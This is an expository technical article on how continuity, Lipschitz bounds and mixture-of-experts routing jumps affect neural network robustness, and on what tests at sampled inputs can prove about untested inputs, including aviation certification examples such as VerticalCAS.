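Pasten and colleagues define a model as eventually learning an infinite sequence if, from some point on, the correct next token always leads every other token by at least a fixed amount. Every sequence that a model learns in this sense has a neighbourhood of some radius δ in which the model can't learn any other sequence, except those that differ from the first in only finitely many places. They call this property isolation. It implies that no such model learns every repeating sequence, although for any finite set of them, some model learns the whole set. For example, a model that has learned the all-zeros sequence with δ above 0.001 can't also learn the sequence that has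 a 1 after every 999 zeros.

The fixed lead is essential because, if the lead may shrink towards zero as the text gets longer, the most likely token can still be correct every time. The title refers to doubts and dilemmas because a model either becomes less certain or fails on some sequences.

### Does the limit show up in practice?

Pasten and colleagues tested several open models, all much smaller than today's leading systems. In the first test, they replaced random symbols in a row of 190 zeros. Changing one symbol never changed the predicted next symbol in 100 trials per model. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence for a limitation, because zero is still a sensible guess when the row contains 189 zeros and a single 1.

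The second test paired each of 100 correct Python functions with a version that differed by a single token and had a syntax error. The models had to predict whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B gave different answers to the two versions in 21% of cases, and phi-4 in none. These models may simply be bad at finding syntax errors. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models gave different answers more often.

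In the third test, Llama 2 7B had to continue a repeating pattern of zeros with a single 1. It succeeded up to a certain period length and failed beyond it. The theorem predicts such a limit, but it rose when the prompt contained more repetitions. With at most ten repetitions in the prompt, some failures may be due to too few examples rather than isolation.

None of these tests measures δ. If a model's δ were one in a million, the theorem would not cover any change to a prompt shorter than a million tokens, because changing even one token would exceed δ.

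One way around the theorem is to multiply the dot products by the logarithm of the text's length n. Suppose one token's dot product (after the usual scaling) is 1 and the other n tokens' are 0. Ordinary attention gives that token a weight of e and the others a combined weight of n, so its share approaches zero as the text grows. With the extra factor, its weight is n, so it keeps half the attention. Pasten and colleagues found that this change made models more sensitive to altered symbols.

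Setting ε to zero in layer normalisation also makes the network discontinuous. Chiang and Cholak used this to compute parity (whether a text contains an odd number of 1s) with high certainty at any length. Parity is hard for a continuous network because changing any one symbol reverses the answer.

A model can also write out intermediate steps before answering. A fixed number of steps doesn't help, since the theorem covers any fixed number of layers. But the proof no longer applies if the number of steps grows with the length of the text.

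### Choosing a token and feeding it back

The choice of the most likely token must jump somewhere, as any choice from a finite list does on a connected space. In a language model, the jump also affects everything that follows. If "yes" has a probability of 0.501 and "no" has 0.499, a tiny change can reverse their order. The network then continues from a text that differs by one token, and the rest of the answer may support the opposite conclusion. Rounding differences caused by adding the same numbers in a different order can be enough to do this.

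Many programs instead choose the next token at random according to the probabilities, after dividing the scores by a number T called the temperature. If there are two tokens and the first leads by a score margin m, its probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)),

which has a slope of 1/(4T) at m = 0. At T = 1 the slope is 0.25, and at T = 0.01 it is 25. As T approaches zero, the curve approaches a step.

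In a dense transformer sampled at a fixed positive temperature, each next-token probability depends continuously on the vectors that represent the prompt. The probability of a particular ten-token answer is the product of ten such probabilities, so it is continuous too. A small enough change to the vectors therefore barely changes how often each answer appears, even though any single answer is discrete.

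### Mixture-of-experts models have real jumps

In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each token. This design lets a model have many more parameters without using them all on every token. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok among the systems that use it.

The usual method is top-k routing. The router calculates a score for each expert, typically an affine function of the token's vector, and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. It turns those k scores into weights with softmax, and the layer returns the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

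Suppose one expert always outputs +1 and has router score x, while another always outputs −1 and has router score −x. If k is 1, the layer outputs +1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. The layer is then a sign neuron, with a jump of 2 at x = 0, where the scores tie, even though both experts and both router scores are continuous.

With larger k, the experts that stay selected make the jump smaller. If k is 2 and we add a third expert that always outputs 0 and has a router score of 1, that expert is always selected near x = 0, with a weight of about 0.73. The other selected expert outputs either +1 or −1 and has a weight of about 0.27, so the combined output jumps between 0.27 and −0.27. There would be no jump if the two tied experts gave the same output.

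Running every expert on every token and weighting their outputs by softmax would remove the jumps. In the two-expert example, the output would be tanh(x), whose slope never exceeds 1. But this would require the extra computation that sparse routing is meant to avoid.

### How close are inputs to a jump?

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, classify the jumps by the number of experts that tie for the last place. If two experts tie, the discontinuity has order 1. If n + 1 tie, it has order n. (They define this for k greater than 1 and less than the number of experts.)

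Each additional tie adds an equation and so removes a dimension. With three-dimensional vectors, discontinuities of order 1 lie on planes and those of order 2 on lines. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that the share of a ball of radius R that lies within ε of the order-n discontinuities shrinks in proportion to (ε/R)ⁿ when ε/R is small. In a three-dimensional ball of radius 10, about 1.5% of the volume is within 0.1 of a plane through the centre, but only 0.015% is within 0.1 of a line through it.

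These figures change greatly in the high-dimensional spaces that language models use. In 4,096 dimensions, with the same ratio of 0.01, about 48% of the ball is near a single order-1 boundary through the centre, and 19% is near a single order-2 one. Higher orders become negligible only at much smaller distances. There are also many boundaries, since 64 experts form 2,016 pairs. The theorem therefore shows which type of jump dominates at small distances, but not that jumps are rare. The percentages also assume that points fill the ball evenly, which real token vectors don't.

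The second result is that a vector moving randomly, following Brownian motion, will with probability 1 eventually reach a discontinuity, and the first one it reaches will have order 1. The vector's movement at right angles to a flat boundary is a one-dimensional random walk, which eventually reaches every point on its line. To reach an order-2 discontinuity, a two-dimensional random walk would have to hit one exact point, which has probability zero.

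If r is the distance to the nearest boundary, measured relative to the strength of the noise, the probability of reaching a boundary by time t is at least

2·(1 − Φ(r/√t)).

For r = 1, this is 32% at time 1, 62% at time 4 and 92% at time 100. But an attacker would look for a boundary where the two experts disagree strongly, rather than move at random. Tran Huu and colleagues leave such directed changes to future work.

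### Smoothing the jumps

Their remedy is to include any unselected expert whose score is within ε of the lowest selected score. The layer multiplies that expert's weight by a factor that falls continuously from 1 at a tie to 0 when the gap reaches ε.

In the two-expert example, let ε be 0.2 and let the factor fall linearly. At x = 0, the experts have equal weight and the output is 0. At x = 0.05, the scores are 0.1 apart, so the factor halves the lower-scoring expert's weight and the output is about 0.38. From x = 0.1 upwards, only the higher-scoring expert contributes and the output is 1. The jump is now a climb from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.2, with an average slope of 10. A smaller ε brings in fewer extra experts but makes the climb steeper.

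During training, the method adjusts ε to keep the average number of experts per token near a target. Tran Huu and colleagues allowed an average of half an extra expert per token, so a model that normally used two used about 2.5. They measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

| Routing | Experts per token | Ordinary text | Attacked text |
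|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 2 | 35.52 | 44.18 |
| Smoothed in training, then top-2 | 2 | 34.62 | 43.18 |
| Smoothed throughout | about 2.5 | 34.35 | 42.85 |

Smoothing improved prediction on both kinds of text, but it didn't make the model less sensitive to the attack, which raised perplexity by 24% with ordinary routing and 25% with smoothing. When Tran Huu and colleagues gradually removed the smoothing during training, the jumps returned, but about three quarters of the improvement remained. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from easier training rather than from a continuous final model.

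On a 5.6-billion-parameter model for images and text, smoothing raised the average benchmark score from 54.53 to 55.07.

### Do the jumps make models easier to fool?

An earlier study, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022), suggests that the jumps in trained models can be fairly harmless. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues started from Bubeck and Sellke's law that robustness can require many parameters, and asked whether experts could supply them without much extra computation.

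Puigcerver and colleagues compared a dense image transformer with a version in which every second feed-forward layer had 32 experts and used two for each part of the image. On ImageNet, the version with experts made fewer errors under projected gradient descent across a wide range of attack sizes. The attacks changed up to about 20% of the expert selections in the first layer with experts, and a stronger attack changed about 50%. They infer that experts tied near a routing boundary usually give similar outputs, which would make the jumps small.

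The comparison slightly favoured the model with experts. Puigcerver and colleagues describe the two models as using the same amount of computation, but by their own figures the model with experts uses 12.4 billion operations per image and the dense one uses 8.9 billion. The model with experts also began with a lower error rate, 17.8% instead of 19.3%. Both attacks follow gradients, and attacks of that kind had made k-winners-take-all networks look more robust than they were. A more convincing test would also include an attack designed to find input changes that do harm by switching which experts the model uses.

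### Certifying a routed model

Wang and colleagues found that, in two open language models, perturbing the input changed the selected experts for more than half of the tokens. They argue that this undermines existing robustness certificates, because those assume the same computation runs on every input. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, attacks within the certified region changed the model's answer for more than 30% of the certificates.

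Those certificates came from a form of randomized smoothing that hides random tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. Smoothing also works for discontinuous networks, so routing changes alone can't invalidate the certificates, and the violations must have another cause. For example, the attacks may have caused errors in single runs of the network, which the certificates don't cover. Too few random samples or a programming error could also produce false certificates.

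CertMoE adds a check on the routing. It hides random tokens many times and records how often each expert is among the most used for the whole text. It then forms a pool of the most frequent experts, larger than the number selected at once, and certifies that changing up to a given number of tokens won't bring in an expert from outside the pool. Finally, it restricts the network to this pool and certifies the label by randomized smoothing. The combined certificate's chance of being wrong is at most the sum of the two parts' chances of being wrong.

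Wang and colleagues report that this reduced the violation rate from more than 30% to zero in one case, at roughly twice the running time. But the routing check covers the experts used most across the whole text. The real network routes each token separately, so a token could still use an expert outside the pool. Wang and colleagues also found that a larger pool yields more certificates but may allow more violations. This suggests that the method works at least partly by not certifying texts whose routing is unstable. Such a filter can be useful even if the jumps did not cause the original violations.

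## What do tests at some inputs show about the inputs between them?

Tests at some inputs show nothing certain on their own about the inputs between them, however smooth the network is. They can give certainty if the tester also knows how fast the network's scores can change. Engineers have long used this kind of reasoning when they test a structure or a circuit under some conditions and infer that it will behave similarly under the conditions in between. Computer scientists have doubted since the 1970s that this works for software.

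### Parnas's objection

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, gave the best-known statement of the doubt that tests at some inputs show what happens between them. He was an engineer who had just resigned from a panel advising the US missile defence programme, known as Star Wars. He explained why software is less reliable than other products by contrasting it with analog systems, such as simple electrical circuits. Continuous functions describe an analog system, so it "can contain no hidden surprises", and small changes in the input always cause correspondingly small changes in the output. Mathematical analysis rules out surprises as long as every component stays within its normal range, and tests check that the components stay within that range.

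Early digital systems were not continuous, but they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have many more states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. Software has little repetition and too many states to test, and its functions are not continuous.

Parnas also describes hybrid systems, such as circuits with diodes, which behave continuously within each of a few operating states. A ReLU network fits this description because it is affine within each activation pattern. Parnas's method is to analyse each state separately, which is practical only if there are few states, but a single layer of 192 neurons can have 2^192 activation patterns.

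The word "correspondingly" implies more than continuity. The steep ramp is continuous, but its sudden climb from 0 to 1 would surprise most engineers.

When Scott Rosenberg summarised the paper on his blog Wordyard in 2007, he went further and wrote that the values of an analog system at two points reveal all its behaviour in between, as with the volume knob on a radio. Continuity guarantees much less. If the radio is soft at 2 and loud at 10, it must pass through every volume in between as the knob turns, but it could also be silent at 5 and deafening at 6. Real knobs are predictable because turning them up never makes the sound quieter. If a function never decreases, two tests do bound all its values between them. Image classifiers lack this property, since brightening a pixel can raise the score for "cat" in one photograph and lower it in another.

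### Every program agrees with a smooth function

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, listed "the absence of continuity" among the obstacles to proving programs correct, six years before Parnas wrote. DeMillo and Lipton (1991) later showed that continuity is easy to supply. *Defining Software by Continuous, Smooth Functions* proves that every discrete program agrees with some smooth function on all the program's legal states.

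A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose a program takes a whole number and returns 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. The function

sin²(πx/2)

gives the same answers at every whole number and is smooth everywhere. The program never receives the numbers in between, so the function can do whatever it needs to there.

Suppose a program returns 1 for 123,456,789 and 0 for every other whole number up to four billion. A smooth function matches the program on all these inputs if it is 0 everywhere except for a bump of height 1, centred on 123,456,789 and too narrow to reach the neighbouring whole numbers. A smooth function can match any finite table of answers, even a random one, using one such bump per input, with its height set to that input's answer.

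Someone could test this program on a billion other numbers and get 0 every time. A limit on the rate of change would make those tests more informative, but the existence of the smooth function would not. If the output could change by at most 0.0001 per unit, a single test that returned 0 at 123,456,000 would guarantee an output below 0.08 at 123,456,789. The program's output changes by 1 within one unit, so no function with that limit agrees with it.

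Parnas was right that programs can behave unexpectedly between tested inputs, and ReLU networks can too, even though they are continuous. For example, a ReLU network can compute the tent map applied 20 times, which returns 0 at every multiple of 1/1024 from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 many times between each neighboring pair.

### When the inference is valid

Three premises together make the inference from tests valid:

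1. The score margin has a known Lipschitz constant L, or at least a known upper bound on it, throughout the region of interest.
2. The tester has measured the score margin m at each test point, and not just the label.
3. Every input in the region is closer than m/L to some test point with margin m.

The network then gives every input in the region the same label as a nearby test point. This follows from applying the Lipschitz certificate at each test point. If L is 20 and every margin is above 0.2, all inputs within a distance of 0.01 of a test point get the same label as that point.

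Tests can be further apart where the margin is larger. Suppose the margin is 0.1 + x for x between 0 and 1, so that L is 1. A tester who assumed the lowest margin everywhere would let each test cover 0.1 in both directions and would need five tests. But the margin at x = 0.5 is 0.6, so a single test there covers the whole interval. A program can test the centre of a box, stop if the margin there is large enough for the whole box, and otherwise split the box and repeat the process on each piece.

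No number of tests can cover all of a region that contains a decision boundary. The margin is zero at the boundary, so no test's safe distance reaches it, and tests closer to the boundary have shorter safe distances. The tester therefore has to leave a strip around the boundary unproved.

The argument also shows only that the label stays the same, which is desirable only if the correct answer stays the same too. A collision-avoidance system should change its advice as another aircraft approaches, so its tester has to know where the correct advice changes.

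### The number of tests

Suppose each input has d entries between 0 and 1, and each test covers every input whose entries all differ from the test's by at most 0.01. Each test therefore covers a cube of width 0.02. Fifty such cubes fit along each side of the input region, so a grid needs 50^d tests to cover it. No other arrangement can cover the region with fewer, because 50^d cubes of this size have the same total volume as the region.

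| Number of inputs | Tests needed to cover the region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 |
| 784 | about 10^1332 |

At a million tests per second, testing the five-input network takes about five minutes. No computer could run all the tests for the 784-pixel image, and a smaller Lipschitz constant would hardly help. Halving L doubles the distance each test covers, which reduces the count for five inputs to about 9.8 million but the count for the image only to about 10^1096. Even if each test covered half the brightness range of every pixel, the image would need 2^784 tests, or about 10^236.

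Straight-line distance requires even more tests, because a ball of radius 0.01 is much smaller than a cube of half-width 0.01. With five inputs, a simple grid would need about 17.6 billion tests.

Most points in the 784-dimensional cube look like television static, so a tester might want to cover only realistic photographs. That could take far fewer tests, but the tester would first have to define the set of realistic photographs precisely enough to check that the tests cover it.

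### Leaving out a premise

Without a limit on its Lipschitz constant L, a continuous function can take any value between two tests. Suppose the tests are 0.02 apart and the margin is 0.5 at each. The margin can fall below zero and recover between them if its slope is a little steeper than 50 in each direction. Knowing that L is at most 50 rules this out.

The largest ratio of output change to input change among the tests gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L, but limiting how much the scores can change between tests requires an upper bound. For the tent map tested at multiples of 1/1024, this lower bound is zero, while the true constant is over a million. If the scores can jump, no finite L exists, and the tester needs other information, such as the distance to the nearest border.

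Suppose instead that L is known to be 1 but the tester records only labels, not margins. Two tests 0.02 apart both return "cat". If the margin is 0.001 at each, the label is guaranteed only within 0.001 of each tested input. Halfway between them, the margin can fall to −0.009, so another label can win there.

Gaps in coverage are just as damaging. If L = 1 and every test has a margin of 0.2, the tests don't rule out a failure at an input 0.3 away from all of them. Even a million tests in one corner of the region would leave the rest as uncertain as before.

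### Random tests

Statistical testing avoids all three premises by answering a different question. If a network fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, then n independent random tests from the same source all pass with a probability of

(1 − p)^n.

If a randomly drawn input fails with probability p, then n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. So if 3,000 random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. (One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.) The bound doesn't depend on continuity or on the input's dimension, and it would hold for a lookup table filled with random answers. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one input in a million fails takes about three million tests without a failure, whether each input consists of five numbers or 784.

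The bound applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. A network tested on daytime photographs could fail on every photograph taken at night. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) therefore call it an essential prerequisite to check that incoming data fit the distribution identified during development. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, their joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, also warns that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantees. If engineers keep adjusting a network until it passes a fixed set of tests, those tests are no longer a random sample for the final network.

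A low failure rate also doesn't protect against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. One of Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks would have passed a statistical test with random noise, although deliberately chosen changes smaller than that noise fooled it on every training image. The test's bound on the failure rate under such noise would still have been correct.

Random tests don't solve this problem, because they can't practically find every pocket of failures. With five inputs, a particular failing cube of width 0.02 fills 0.02⁵ of the region, or about one part in 312 million. A 95% chance of hitting it requires about 940 million random tests, three times as many as the grid. With 784 inputs, neither random tests nor a grid is feasible.

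### Nearby weights

Engineers often change a network slightly after testing it, by training it further or rounding its weights. A ReLU network's scores for any given input are a continuous function of its weights, so we might expect a slightly altered network to be about as robust as the original.

In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) prove that two networks with the same architecture can both classify all the training and test data correctly even though one is robust and the other is unstable on nearly half of the data. They construct such pairs with the largest difference between the two networks' weights and biases as small as we like.

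A version with four inputs shows how. Class 1 consists of the 16 points whose coordinates are all 0.5 or −0.5. These points are all at a straight-line distance of 1 from the origin. Class 0 consists of other points at the same distance that have at least one coordinate beyond 0.6 in size, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). Each network computes

κ·(ReLU(|x₁| − c) + … + ReLU(|x₄| − c))

and answers 1 only if the total is zero, which means that no coordinate is larger than c in size. The constant κ is positive.

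The unstable network has c = 0.5, so every point in class 1 lies exactly on its decision boundary. A tiny random change leaves the answer at 1 only if it moves all four coordinates inwards, so it flips the answer with probability 15/16. With 20 coordinates, all but about one in a million such changes flip it. The robust network has c = 0.55, and no change smaller than 0.05 flips its answer on any of the data.

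The two networks differ only in their biases, by 0.05κ, which is 0.00000005 if κ is one millionth. The labels don't depend on κ, because a positive total stays positive when we shrink it. Shrinking κ makes the Lipschitz constant of the total as small as we like, but doesn't make the unstable network any more robust.

Part of this closeness comes from the choice of units. Shrinking κ shrinks the weights and biases together, so the biases still differ by 10% in relative terms. But the example does show that we can't assume a robustness result still holds just because the absolute change to the weights is small. To infer that it does, we again need a margin and a rate. If a network's margin at some input is m, and changing the weights by one unit changes that margin by at most K, then a weight change smaller than m/K can't change the label there. In the unstable network, the total at every point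 in class 1 is exactly at the threshold, so the margin at those points is zero.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that training may be unable to distinguish stable from unstable solutions, even with penalties on large weights. Their theorem assumes a loss that depends only on the labels. A loss that requires a positive certified radius at every training point would rule out the unstable network, because points on the boundary can't have one. Bastounis and colleagues suggest adversarial training as another possible remedy, but note that checking every point near each example can be overwhelming when there are many inputs.

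They also show that the next example may not be robust even if all the available data are certified. In a version with 20 inputs, suppose we move one of the class 1 points outwards until it lies on the robust network's boundary. A random example has about a one in 2.1 million chance of being that point, so 60,000 training and test examples all miss it 97% of the time. When they do, all of them are robust, but one possible future example is not. This is consistent with the statistical bound, which would only limit fragile examples to fewer than one in 20,000.

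### Coverage in aviation

In 2024, the aviation regulator EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA anticipates "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". The ODD, or operational design domain, is the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. EASA suggests dividing this range into small boxes but leaves open how an applicant should show that the coverage is complete.

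Stefani and colleagues propose a procedure and try it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

| Variable | Range | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
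| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine options | 9 |

Multiplying the numbers of cells gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues reduce these to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and keeping the other aircraft in level flight. They then remove encounters that can't lead to a near-collision in the time available. With 10 seconds left, for example, an aircraft climbing at full speed covers 533 feet, so one that starts more than 633 feet away in altitude can't enter the 100-foot danger zone. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

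This leaves 76,416 cells. The existing simulations recorded 1.97 million states but covered only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.62%. They were not designed to cover the whole range. The procedure lists the cells they missed, which engineers can test next.

Stefani and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination. The system uses the previous advice to keep its instructions consistent, so results from tests with one previous advice may not hold for the other eight. Encounters where the aircraft are moving apart could also matter, because a faulty system might tell the pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft's altitude.

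A cell counts as covered if it contains at least one test. Stefani and colleagues call this coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, because testing a cell doesn't show that the network behaves correctly throughout it. The cells help with the third premise of the covering argument, but the first two are missing.

Bounds on how much the margin of the advice can change within a cell would turn coverage into a proof. Each cell is 30 feet, 200 feet per minute and one second wide. Suppose the margin can change by at most 0.06 across the 30 feet, 0.06 across the 200 feet per minute and 0.05 across the one second. Then a single test anywhere in the cell with a margin above 0.17, the sum of these bounds, proves that the advice is the same throughout the cell, as long as the variables that the procedure ignored stay fixed. If the margin is smaller, the cell needs more tests or a proof by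 a verifier.

*IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods can assess a network's stability and robustness for several certification objectives. The study demonstrated these methods on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last, but found that the tools need further development to handle larger networks.

The rules are still being developed. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation on them and a second proposal planned for 2026.

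### Combining samples with Lipschitz bounds

The covering argument is most practical when only a few quantities vary. An image may have 784 pixels, but its rotations depend on a single angle. Suppose we want to show that a digit keeps its label when it rotates by up to 10 degrees either way. If the score margin changes by at most 0.5 per degree and is above 0.1 at every test, each test covers the angles within 0.2 degrees of it. Fifty evenly spaced tests are then enough to cover the whole range.

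It is hard to find a good limit on how much the whole network's output can change per degree of rotation. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by applying the Lipschitz argument only to the pixels. As an image rotates, each pixel's brightness follows a curve that has kinks but no jumps. The method samples this curve at random angles and fits straight lines below and above it, as close to the curve as possible without crossing it at any sampled angle.

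The curve may cross a line between two samples, so the method calculates how far past the line it could go. Suppose the curve is 0.002 above its lower line at one end of a stretch 0.2 degrees wide, and the gap between the curve and the line can change by at most 0.05 per degree. The gap can shrink by at most 0.01 over the stretch, so the curve can fall at most 0.008 below the line. Lowering the line by 0.008 makes it a valid bound for every angle in that stretch. If this bound is too loose, the method splits the stretch and samples again to get a tighter one.

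The adjusted lines enclose every image that the rotation can produce, along with some that it can't. An ordinary verifier then tries to prove that the label stays the same for all of them. An earlier method by Pei and colleagues divided the transformations into a finite number of steps, so it could verify robustness by running the network on each one. Batten and colleagues let the angle vary continuously, which makes it impossible to run the network on every angle.

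The same approach works for scaling, shearing and shifting the image. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Batten and colleagues settled up to 32% more cases than existing methods. But each additional type of change adds at least one quantity to sample, so the number of stretches to check can again grow exponentially.
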